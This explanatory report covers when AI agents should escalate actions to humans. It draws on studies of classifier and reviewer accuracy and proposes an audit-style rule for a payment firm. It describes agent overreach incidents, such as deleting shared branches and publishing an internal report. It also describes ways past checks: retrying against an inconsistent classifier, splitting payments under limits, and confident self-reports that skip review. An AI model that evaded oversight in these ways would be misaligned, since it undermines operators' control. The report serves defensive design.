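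Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score and treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements. The payment firm therefore couldn't adopt the rule "escalate anything above 4", because nothing connects a 4 to a particular loss. The 0 to 10 harm scale in Anthropic's August 2026 study is easier to apply because it includes examples. The study used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so a destructive action still gets a high harm score when the user requested it.

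### Do raters agree?

If raters often disagree about which actions are serious, a rule that depends on their judgement will be unreliable. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters when serious actions are rare. For example, two reviewers who each flagged 5% of payments at random would still agree on about 90.5% of payments.

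Agreement between raters depends heavily on the question they are asked. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had three people label what 120 tools could do, such as spend money or delete something. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked three security experts whether written evidence authorised an action, for example whether a manager had withdrawn an earlier permission. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) had three AI models grade the harm in 188 records of agents' work on a seven-level scale.

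In other studies, raters gave a verdict on each action. The raters in *AURA-Eval* (2026) decided whether an agent's action was safe, and Pochampally's annotators decided whether the agent should go ahead. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had AI models act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The models classified 125 coding-agent actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden.

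| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---:|
| Jing and colleagues | Whether the evidence authorises the action | 0.91 |
| Owiredu-Ashley | How much harm the agent did | 0.91 |
| Yan | What a tool can do | 0.88–0.89 |
| *AURA-Eval* | Whether the action is safe | 0.76 |
| Pochampally | Whether the agent should act or hold back | 0.54 |
| Turan | Whether the action is safe, needs approval or is forbidden | 0.52 |

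These figures are only roughly comparable because some studies used harder cases than others, and Turan deliberately picked difficult ones. The pattern still makes sense, because two people can agree that an action permanently deletes a file but disagree about whether it is worth an interruption, depending on how much risk they accept. Turan's pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. A firm can decide how much risk to accept before the agent starts work, much as auditors set overall materiality before they find any errors.

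An annotator's confidence is a poor guide to whether others would agree. One of Pochampally's three annotators gave the highest confidence rating to 155 of 156 answers, but disagreed about whether to act with one of the other annotators in 20% of the scenarios and with the other in 26%.

Raters seem to find it easier to rank harms by severity. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a study of hazards involving robots, two AI models' severity scores had a rank correlation of 0.94. People agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs. However, the two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, which left out many pairs that were close in severity.

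High agreement can also hide shared mistakes. Owiredu-Ashley reserved the top level for chains of increasingly serious harmful actions, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the evidence. All three models graded every such chain two levels too low, as if only the worst single action counted. The sample had only three such chains, so this is weak evidence, but rules that judge one payment at a time have the same flaw. The high overall agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because 173 of the 188 records belonged to just two of the seven levels by Owiredu-Ashley's reference labels, so the models had little chance to disagree about the others.

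When raters disagree about an action's risk, they may disagree by a lot. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people rated the risk of agents' tool calls from 0 to 3 and gave the same score 91.5% of the time. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raised this only to 91.7%, so nearly all the scores that differed did so by at least two points. In those cases, one rater saw a real risk where another saw little or none.

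Even a single model can classify the same action differently on different runs. Gomes and McPeak call this "flapping" in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The classifier that reviews agents' actions in the coding tool Cursor might allow the same case six times and block it four times, which they usually traced to a vague policy or prompt. Yan similarly found that a model labelling each tool ten times gave inconsistent action labels to five of ten difficult tools, but labelled ten clear ones the same way every time.

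Flapping is dangerous if the agent can retry a blocked action. If a classifier blocks an action 40% of the time and each attempt is independent, the agent has about a 94% chance of getting it through within three attempts. But flapping is easy to detect. The payment firm could run each case in a sample through its classifier ten times and rewrite the rule wherever the verdict changes.

### How often a classifier is right

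In March 2026 Anthropic reported how well Claude Code's auto mode classifier separated dangerous actions from ordinary ones. Among 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the system blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Employees had refused these 52 actions or the company had flagged them later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

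The classifier has a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. On its own, the first stage would have missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage removes most of the needless blocks, but it lets through some overreaching actions that the first had caught.

The payment firm can work out whether such a trade is worthwhile. Suppose a similar classifier decided which of the 2,000 monthly payments to escalate, and 20 of them were bad. The first stage alone would flag about 168 good payments and miss one or two bad ones, while both stages together would flag about eight good payments and miss three or four bad ones. Using only the first stage would therefore catch about two more bad payments but needlessly escalate about 160 more good ones. At $5 a review, each extra bad payment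 caught would cost about $390, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, so better severity ratings would not have prevented those misses. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In others, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

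Models can judge consent well when the evidence is clear. In the study by Jing and colleagues, two of eight AI systems matched the experts on all 160 test cases. Three others each wrongly approved six to seventeen of the 80 forbidden actions and wrongly refused eight to fifteen of the 80 permitted ones. The test cases stated who had granted permission and whether it still applied, whereas a real user might say "sort out the invoices" and never mention the agent's authority again.

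Adding a second AI reviewer may not help. When Jing and colleagues required two reviewers to approve each of 1,215 permission requests, the second refused the only request the first had wrongly approved, but also 171 legitimate requests that the first would have allowed.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found much worse results on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. In each prompt, the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

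The researchers don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they tested a much harder set of requests. Their work also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the system. But the gap shows that an error rate measured on one kind of work can be badly wrong for another. At the payment firm, a change to a supplier's bank details would be like the file edits, because a classifier that checked only payments would miss it.

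### How carefully people review

Anthropic's August 2026 study is the largest test of human reviewers. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work with an agent. In each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

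The testers added little to what the classifier caught. The classifier allowed 116 of the commands, and testers stopped only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

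Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. This high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless, because most prompts concern harmless actions. If 99% of the actions were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they evidently read the plans, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because it is dangerous.

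Many people stop reviewing individual actions. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. Interrupting works for a program that is going in the wrong direction, but it comes too late for a payment that has already gone out.

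*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

Anthropic's experiment has important limits. The company sells the product that did better. Its testers worked in an artificial environment, with no projects of their own to lose, and may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. And a high score on dangerous commands doesn't show that a classifier can tell them from safe ones, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

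Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each, and 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, the comparison covers only sessions that the company's safety system had flagged. If that system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, the rates of serious harm among all sessions would be at least 0.063% and 0.072%, and manual approval could be slightly safer. Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

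Reviewers did better in independent studies, but were still far from perfect. Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. Some of the seven were hardly dangerous, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed, so blocking them is a different test from blocking a clearly destructive command.

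Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks harmless in an ordinary approval prompt. Volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with ordinary prompts, and 24.2% when the prompt also showed the user's original instruction, what the agent had done and what the action would lead to.

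Half of the requests in that study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A finance clerk who sees one bad payment in a hundred has much less reason to expect the next payment to be bad.

### What weak review does to the break-even line

The break-even rule says to escalate when *d* × *p* × *L* exceeds *c*, where *d* is the share of bad actions that a reviewer stops. With a perfect reviewer, a 1% chance of error and a $5 review, the line was a loss of $500. With the testers' rate of 13.6%, it becomes:

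$5 ÷ (0.136 × 0.01) ≈ $3,676

The other measurements give very different lines:

| Reviewers | Share of bad actions stopped | Line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $10,000 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | $3,676 |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | 17% | $2,941 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | $1,111 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | $839 |
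| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with consequences | 75.8% | $659 |

None of these studies involved people who approve invoices for a living, so the firm can't simply adopt one of their figures. But the quality of review matters as much as the other terms in the rule. If a reviewer stops 13.6% of bad payments, checking an $800 invoice costs $5 and prevents $1.09 of losses on average.

Even a change of bank details is no longer worth checking. A perfect check would prevent an average loss of $30, but a reviewer who stops 13.6% of fraudulent changes prevents an average of only $4.08, which is less than the check costs.

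A check can also pass the test while giving little protection. If the $40,000 payment for the machine had a 1% chance of being wrong, a $5 check by the same reviewer would save the firm $54 on average but leave an expected loss of about $346. An approval prompt that stops one bad action in seven is not an adequate safeguard against losses the firm could not survive.

### Fewer escalations, better ones or automated review?

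The firm could raise its limit from $500 to $3,676. This would waste less of the reviewer's time, but more bad payments would go through unless the reviewer did the remaining reviews much more carefully.

Turan's simulation shows how fewer escalations could make an agent safer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then its reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. When the agent escalates all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones go through, compared with 42% when it escalates only 64% of the actions. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the simulation can't show how quickly real people do.

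Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the beginning. In another part of Yan's experiment, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no more than the participants who reviewed all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but reducing the number of prompts still seems unlikely to be enough.

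Letting users write the rules did not help either. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of overreaching actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed every action individually. Participants could have chosen "never" for private data without blocking anything the task required, but most chose "ask". The firm should block any action that its agent never needs to take, such as raising its own payment limit, instead of relying on someone to refuse it.

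Better prompts look more promising. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log of earlier steps alone cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%. A summary of the consequences seemed to cut them further, but the sample was too small to be sure. Neither format eliminated unsafe approvals in the hardest cases, where the danger depended on several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with each format.

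More informative prompts also have drawbacks. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the summary and 16 with an ordinary prompt, and volunteers wrongly refused 14% of safe requests with the summary and 8% without it. If each wrong refusal costs the firm $100 and a review still costs $5, the break-even line falls only from about $2,940 to $2,510. Wrong refusals would probably be less common where nearly all requests are safe, so this calculation may understate the benefit.

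The firm can also give the reviewer one larger decision by having them check a new supplier once, before the forty payments of $450. Even if the reviewer stopped only 13.6% of fake suppliers, this $5 check would prevent an expected loss of about $24. It also resembles reviewing a plan, which users seem to take more seriously than a stream of prompts.

For a change of bank details, a different kind of check may work better than an improved prompt. Suppose a clerk phones the supplier on a number the firm already has. If the call costs $20 and stops 95% of fraudulent changes, it would prevent an average loss of $28.50, so it is worthwhile even though it costs four times as much as clicking "approve".

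Automated review isn't subject to fatigue and costs far less per action than human review. If a classifier cost one cent per check, stopped 89% of bad payments and wrongly blocked 0.4% of good ones, and each wrongful block cost $100, the break-even line would be about $46. The firm could then use it to check nearly every payment. But with the error rates that Ji and colleagues found among the actions the classifier saw, the same calculation gives a line of about $10,600, mostly because of wrongful blocks. The firm would have to test a classifier on its own payments before relying on it.

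A classifier also does better when it can see what an action will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system runs each command in an isolated environment, shows the effects to an AI approver, and undoes the changes if the approver refuses. In 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking command would secretly destroy a file, harm occurred in 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. The system also blocked only 1.0% of matching safe tasks. The firm can't try out a payment this way, because the bank won't return the money if the approver objects. But its software could show that a change of bank details will redirect $3,000 a month.

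Despite these results, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. But asking a person to repeat the classifier's check adds little, as the six extra catches in Anthropic's experiment show. People are more useful for supplying what the classifier can't know, especially what the user meant. Most of the classifier's mistakes that Anthropic examined were about consent, and a user can answer a question like "Did you want to overwrite the shared history?" better than any model can.

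The firm can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether people catch them. The firm could send its finance department one fake bad payment a week and have the software cancel it if someone approves it. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 in a year, their success rate would be about 60%, with a plausible range of 46% to 72%. At a 1% chance of error, the break-even line would be between about $700 and $1,100.

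## What would an escalation rule modelled on audit materiality look like?

Reviewers miss many of the mistakes put in front of them, so an escalation rule has to be selective about what it sends them. Several rules for AI agents have been published, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, found no settled protocol for handing decisions from agents to people. The rules differ even on an ordinary action such as paying a $450 invoice.

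### Published escalation rules

The shortest rule is a formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. An agent escalates an action if any of three conditions holds:

escalate when *s* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or its cost > *B*

Here *s* is the estimated chance that the action succeeds, *τ* is the lowest acceptable chance, and *B* is the amount the agent may spend without asking. The book's examples of irreversible actions are sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. Whoever deploys the agent has to choose *τ* and *B*.

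*A2H* has the same first two conditions, but its third is that the agent is stuck, for example in a loop. It lists irreversible actions in advance, so the agent does not have to recognise them itself.

Armesto and Kolb use "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an organisation has authorised beforehand. The more material an action is, the surer the agent must be that it fits the task and is authorised. They add that a series of steps may be forbidden even if each step is permitted. For example, a company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Limits on a series should cover cumulative risk, but the proposal doesn't set a threshold.

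A firm could decide how fast the required confidence should rise by using the break-even rule that *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives for a perfect reviewer. Under this rule, the required confidence is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error.

Other rules sort actions into tiers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, for example, uses a deny list, an allow list and human review. It treats actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous" as a separate problem and uses measures such as budget caps to contain them.

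Amazon Web Services' guidance for customers, *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone. It also takes medium-risk actions, but an operator is told about them. High-risk or irreversible actions need a person's approval.

Some designs also account for how sensitive the setting is. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences. It required users to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and it declined some high-risk tasks.

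### How financial regulators rate AI uses

Financial regulators already apply the term "materiality" to AI, though to whole uses of AI and not to single actions. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, consulted on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*. The consultation text defines the materiality of an AI use as its importance to an institution's viability, critical operations and ability to meet legal obligations, including those to customers. The Bank of Japan announced the final version in October 2026.

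The FSB distinguishes materiality from risk, which covers the features of an AI use that could cause harm. An agent with a minor task can still be high-risk if it has access to important systems or a lot of sensitive data. For example, an agent that books meeting rooms is not vital to a bank, but it could do great damage if it also had access to every employee's email.

Both ratings affect how much human oversight an AI use gets. Oversight should also reflect how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is, according to the wording reproduced in Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. Institutions repeat the assessment periodically and after events such as an incident or a decision to extend the AI to critical operations.

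Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, has proposed a single rating of "risk materiality" that combines the two ideas. According to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*, the rating should reflect at least impact, complexity and reliance. MAS said in a press release carried by Mondo Visione that controls should be proportionate to the rating. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and MAS was still reviewing the responses when the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia wrote about it.

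Both regulators want institutions to assess risk twice, before and after controls are in place. An escalation rule should use the first assessment. Otherwise, a firm could rate a payment as low-risk because a person checks it, and then remove the check because the payment is low-risk.

A bank can use these ratings to decide that its payment agent needs stricter limits than its meeting-room agent, but not to decide which of the payment agent's 2,000 monthly payments a person should see. Some banks get closer by certifying an agent for use within defined boundaries, but someone still has to decide what those boundaries are.

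### An audit-style rule

The following rule is original to this report, and nobody has tested it. It applies the methods of auditing to the firm with the payment agent. Software outside the agent takes the first five steps before each action:

1. Block any action that the agent never needs, such as raising its own payment limit. Escalate any action with a qualitative trigger, whatever the amount. The triggers are a change to bank details, the deletion of shared data that the user did not specifically ask to delete, and the release of internal material to the public or to a recipient the firm has never dealt with.
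2. Escalate the action if a mistake could cost more than $500, or more than $200 if the loss would fall on a self-employed supplier. For a payment, use the full amount. For anything else, include the losses that would build up before someone noticed.
3. Add each payment to the running totals and escalate it if any total would pass its limit. The limits are $5,000 of unreviewed payments per supplier in 30 days, $20,000 per supplier between reviews, and $60,000 a day for all payments.
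4. Skip an escalation only if a written exception already covers the action. The exception must give a reason, the name of the person who approved it and an end date.
5. Log every other action and let it go ahead.
6. Each month, have a person check a random sample of the actions that went ahead without review, and use the results to revise the triggers and limits.

Auditors usually start with the amount and then consider qualitative factors, whereas this rule starts with the triggers. The order doesn't affect which actions a person sees, because any of the first three steps can escalate an action on its own, but it does affect what the reviewer reads first. "This changes where $3,000 a month will go" is a better start than "$0, below limit", which could make the change look harmless.

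The software can't work out the possible loss from every action as it happens, so the firm needs to prepare estimates for the common types. For a change to a supplier's bank details, the firm could use the amount it normally pays that supplier in a month.

### The same five cases under each rule

The table applies the rules to five cases from earlier sections. In the first, the agent has a $450 invoice from a known supplier that could easily bear the loss. In the second, someone emails the agent asking it to change a supplier's bank details. In the third, the agent makes forty payments of $450 to one new supplier in a month.

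The last two cases come from Anthropic's incidents. A user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent is about to delete the copies on a shared server. Another agent has failed to save a report to an internal drive and is about to post it on a public site.

Applying the published rules requires some numbers. For the formula, suppose *τ* is 95% and *B* is $500. For the delegation envelope, suppose a review costs $5 and the required confidence follows *Act or Escalate?*. Suppose also that the agent is 99.5% sure of the known supplier's invoice and 99% sure that the new bank details and the new supplier are genuine, and that these estimates are accurate.

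| Case | *Hitchhiker's Guide* formula | Delegation envelope | Deny, allow, ask | AWS tiers | Audit-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $450 invoice, known supplier | Escalate | Proceed | Proceed | Escalate | Proceed |
| Change of bank details | Proceed | Escalate | Escalate, unless the allow list covers it | Escalate, if later payments count as impact | Escalate |
| Forty payments of $450 | Escalate 40 times | Escalate, if the firm caps cumulative risk | Proceed 40 times | Escalate 40 times | Escalate 3 times |
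| Deleting shared branches | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| Posting a report publicly | Escalate, if the firm lists publishing as irreversible | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |

The rules disagree about the $450 invoice because two of them, the formula and the AWS tiers, treat irreversibility as enough reason to require approval. A payment is at least as hard to reverse as a purchase, so under those two rules a person would have to approve all 2,000 payments a month. Under the deny, allow and ask tiers, a small payment can go on the allow list because it would do little damage. The delegation envelope would also let the agent pay, because it requires 98.9% confidence for a possible loss of $450 and the agent's confidence is higher.

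The change of bank details has the opposite problem. It costs nothing, the firm can reverse it, and the agent's 99% confidence exceeds the 95% that the formula requires, so the agent proceeds. But the agent falls short of the 99.8% that the envelope requires for a possible loss of $3,000. The deny, allow and ask tiers help here because they send any unlisted action to a person by default. A firm would lose that protection if it put all edits to supplier records on the allow list. Under the AWS tiers, the result depends on whether the person or system classifying the edit considers what it could lead to.

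Under the formula and the AWS tiers, the forty payments produce forty separate questions about one supplier. The firm could avoid this by no longer counting payments as irreversible, but then every $450 payment would fall under the formula's budget and nobody would review any of them. The deny, allow and ask tiers already let all forty through without review, unless the firm adds a budget cap. Under the envelope, each payment passes at 99%, while a single decision about all $18,000 would require 99.97%. Under the audit-style rule, a person answers only three questions, provided that each review covers the supplier and resets the totals.

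Under all the rules, the agent escalates the deletion of the branches, but for different reasons. Under the formula, it escalates because it is deleting something, so it would escalate even if the user had named the exact branches to delete. Under the envelope and the audit-style rule, it escalates because the request was vague, so the reviewer only has to work out what the user meant.

A firm that copied only the textbook's three examples of irreversible actions could miss the public report, because publishing isn't one of them. Under the envelope, the agent has no authority to publish, so it should not proceed. But the agent in Anthropic's incident thought it was still doing its assigned task, so if it had estimated its own authority, it might have been confident enough to go ahead.

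The audit-style rule does well here partly because these cases helped shape it, so the table is no evidence that it would do better in general. The rule would still miss a fraudster who split the forty payments among four suppliers with separate bank accounts.

### Sampling below the line

The firm's best way to find that fraud is to check some of the payments nobody reviewed. The forty bad payments are 2% of the month's 2,000, so a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 87% of the time. If the reviewer recognised 60% of the bad payments in the sample, the chance of finding the fraud would be about 70%.

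At $5 each, these checks would cost $500 a month, compared with $10,000 for checking every payment. They would come too late to stop the sampled payments, but they could stop next month's. The reviewer would have more time than someone approving payments in a queue, and more evidence, such as a supplier's complaint that its money never arrived.

The firm should also estimate the total from the sample, as auditors do. If two of the 100 payments were wrong, its best estimate would be about 40 wrong payments in the month. That estimate is rough, because two errors in a sample of 100 are consistent with a monthly total anywhere from about 5 to 140.

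The firm can also use samples to check the $500 limit, which assumed that 1% of payments were wrong. If 2% are wrong, the break-even line falls to $250. But suppose the firm finds six errors in 300 sampled payments over three months. The true error rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%, which would put the line between about $115 and $680. That range includes $500, so the firm would have a reason to watch the error rate but not yet a strong reason to change the limit.

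The cause of an error can justify a change much sooner. If the firm finds that a single overpayment came from a misread discount clause, it can correct the agent's instructions the same day.

Random samples are bad at finding rare disasters. If one payment in 2,000 is a serious fraud, a random sample of 100 payments will miss it 95% of the time. The firm can improve its chances by checking more payments just below $500 and more payments to new suppliers, as long as it accounts for the extra checks when it estimates the overall error rate. It should also sample other kinds of action, since a sample of payments would not include a harmful change to the supplier records.

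The escalated actions need checking as well. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared by people and agents, treats it as a warning sign when agents often decline to act. This may mean that the agent lacks a tool, that a policy is unclear or that its limits are badly set. If a trigger fires 200 times in a month and every action turns out to be harmless, the firm should probably narrow the trigger, but it should first plant some errors to check that the reviewers are reading the requests.

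### Who sets the numbers?

*Act or Escalate?* includes a proof that any departure from the best threshold adds avoidable cost. A small departure adds little, so the firm's numbers don't have to be exact. If the right limit is $500 and the firm uses $600, a $600 payment goes unchecked. At a 1% chance of error, this adds an expected loss of $6 but saves a $5 review, so the mistake costs the firm $1.

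If a review costs $20 because a senior accountant does it, the limit should be $2,000, the payment size at which the expected loss is also $20. With a limit of $500, the firm would spend $20 checking an $800 payment to prevent an expected loss of $8.

The finance department knows best what a review costs and how often payments go wrong, but the firm's owners should decide the largest loss the firm is willing to risk. The FSB similarly gives a financial institution's board and senior managers the job of setting boundaries for AI, which may include banning some uses. It also wants the people who test and audit an AI system to be independent of those who develop it. A small firm may not have separate teams, but someone outside the finance department can at least approve the limits.

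### Should the agent know the limits?

An agent that knows the limits can plan when to ask for decisions. It can ask for one decision about an $1,800 order before it starts, or collect five questions and send them together. But it could also split the order into four payments of $450 to stay under a limit, or reveal the limits to someone who tricks it into repeating its instructions.

The firm can tell the agent the limits, provided that separate software enforces them. AWS recommends enforcing its tiers at the gateway that the agent's actions have to pass through. Keeping the limits secret would give little protection, because an agent or a fraudster can find a $500 limit by trial and error. The running totals already allow for people who know the limit. The firm should keep only the choice of payments for the monthly sample secret.

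A more serious problem is relying on what the agent reports about itself. In *Response to Consultation* (2026), a submission to the FSB, governance adviser Shankar Siva objects to systems in which a low confidence score brings in a human. The system produces that score itself, so an error made with high confidence will not trigger a review. Siva proposes checking whether the trigger for a review, the information the reviewer gets, and the means of stopping the system are each independent of the AI system.

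Suppose a mistake would cost $500 and a review costs $5, so the agent needs to be 99% sure to act without review. If it reports 99.5% confidence but is right only 97% of the time, it skips the $5 review and takes on an expected loss of $15. *Act or Escalate?* also proves that the expected cost grows as the agent's confidence becomes less accurate.

For this reason, the audit-style rule does not use the agent's confidence. The firm could still let the agent escalate any action it is unsure about, which would add reviews, but the agent could never skip a required review because it was confident.

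### Will exceptions swallow the rule?

Companies that want to call a large error immaterial can usually find an argument for it, and a busy finance department will likewise find arguments for skipping reviews. If 60 payments a month were above a $500 limit and the firm exempted 45 of them because the suppliers are "trusted", the limit would apply to only a quarter of the payments it was meant to cover.

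Requiring a reason helps only if some reasons are unacceptable. As with the $40,000 machine, an acceptable reason identifies something that reduces the loss. "We have used this supplier for years" is unacceptable because using a supplier for years does not reduce the loss.

Exempt payments should still count towards the daily total, and the firm should sample them more heavily than other payments. It should report each month how much money went out under exceptions. If one exception covers most of the payments above the limit, the firm should change the limit itself and check whether it can justify the new one.

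Records also help the firm show that its controls were working when a particular decision was made. Siva distinguishes such controls from those that an institution has approved. AWS recommends recording who reviewed each action, when they did so, and why they decided as they did. If the firm recorded the same details for exceptions, it could investigate a bad payment without relying on anyone's memory.

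### What does delay cost?

An escalated payment waits until someone answers, and suppliers charge late fees. The firm can reduce the delay by naming a second reviewer, but it also has to decide what happens if nobody replies. AWS recommends a safe default so the agent does not wait indefinitely.

The right default depends on the action. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a customer with two orders asks to cancel one, and the agent can't tell which. The agent sends a colleague a short question with a default answer, which it uses if nobody replies in time. Using the default may be reasonable if the shop can easily restore a cancelled order.

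For a payment, the firm can compare the cost of waiting with the expected loss from paying without a review. Suppose an $800 invoice is due tonight and the late fee is $40. If 1% of such invoices are wrong, paying now has an expected loss of $8, which is less than the late fee.

But a fraudster who learned of this default would send invoices just before the deadline, when the office was empty. Once more than 5% of these last-minute invoices were bad, the expected loss would exceed the $40 fee and the firm would do better to wait. The firm could therefore let a payment go ahead without a reply only if it is below a second limit, such as $1,000, and goes to a known supplier whose bank details haven't changed. Anything with a qualitative trigger should wait for a person, even if the supplier charges a late fee.
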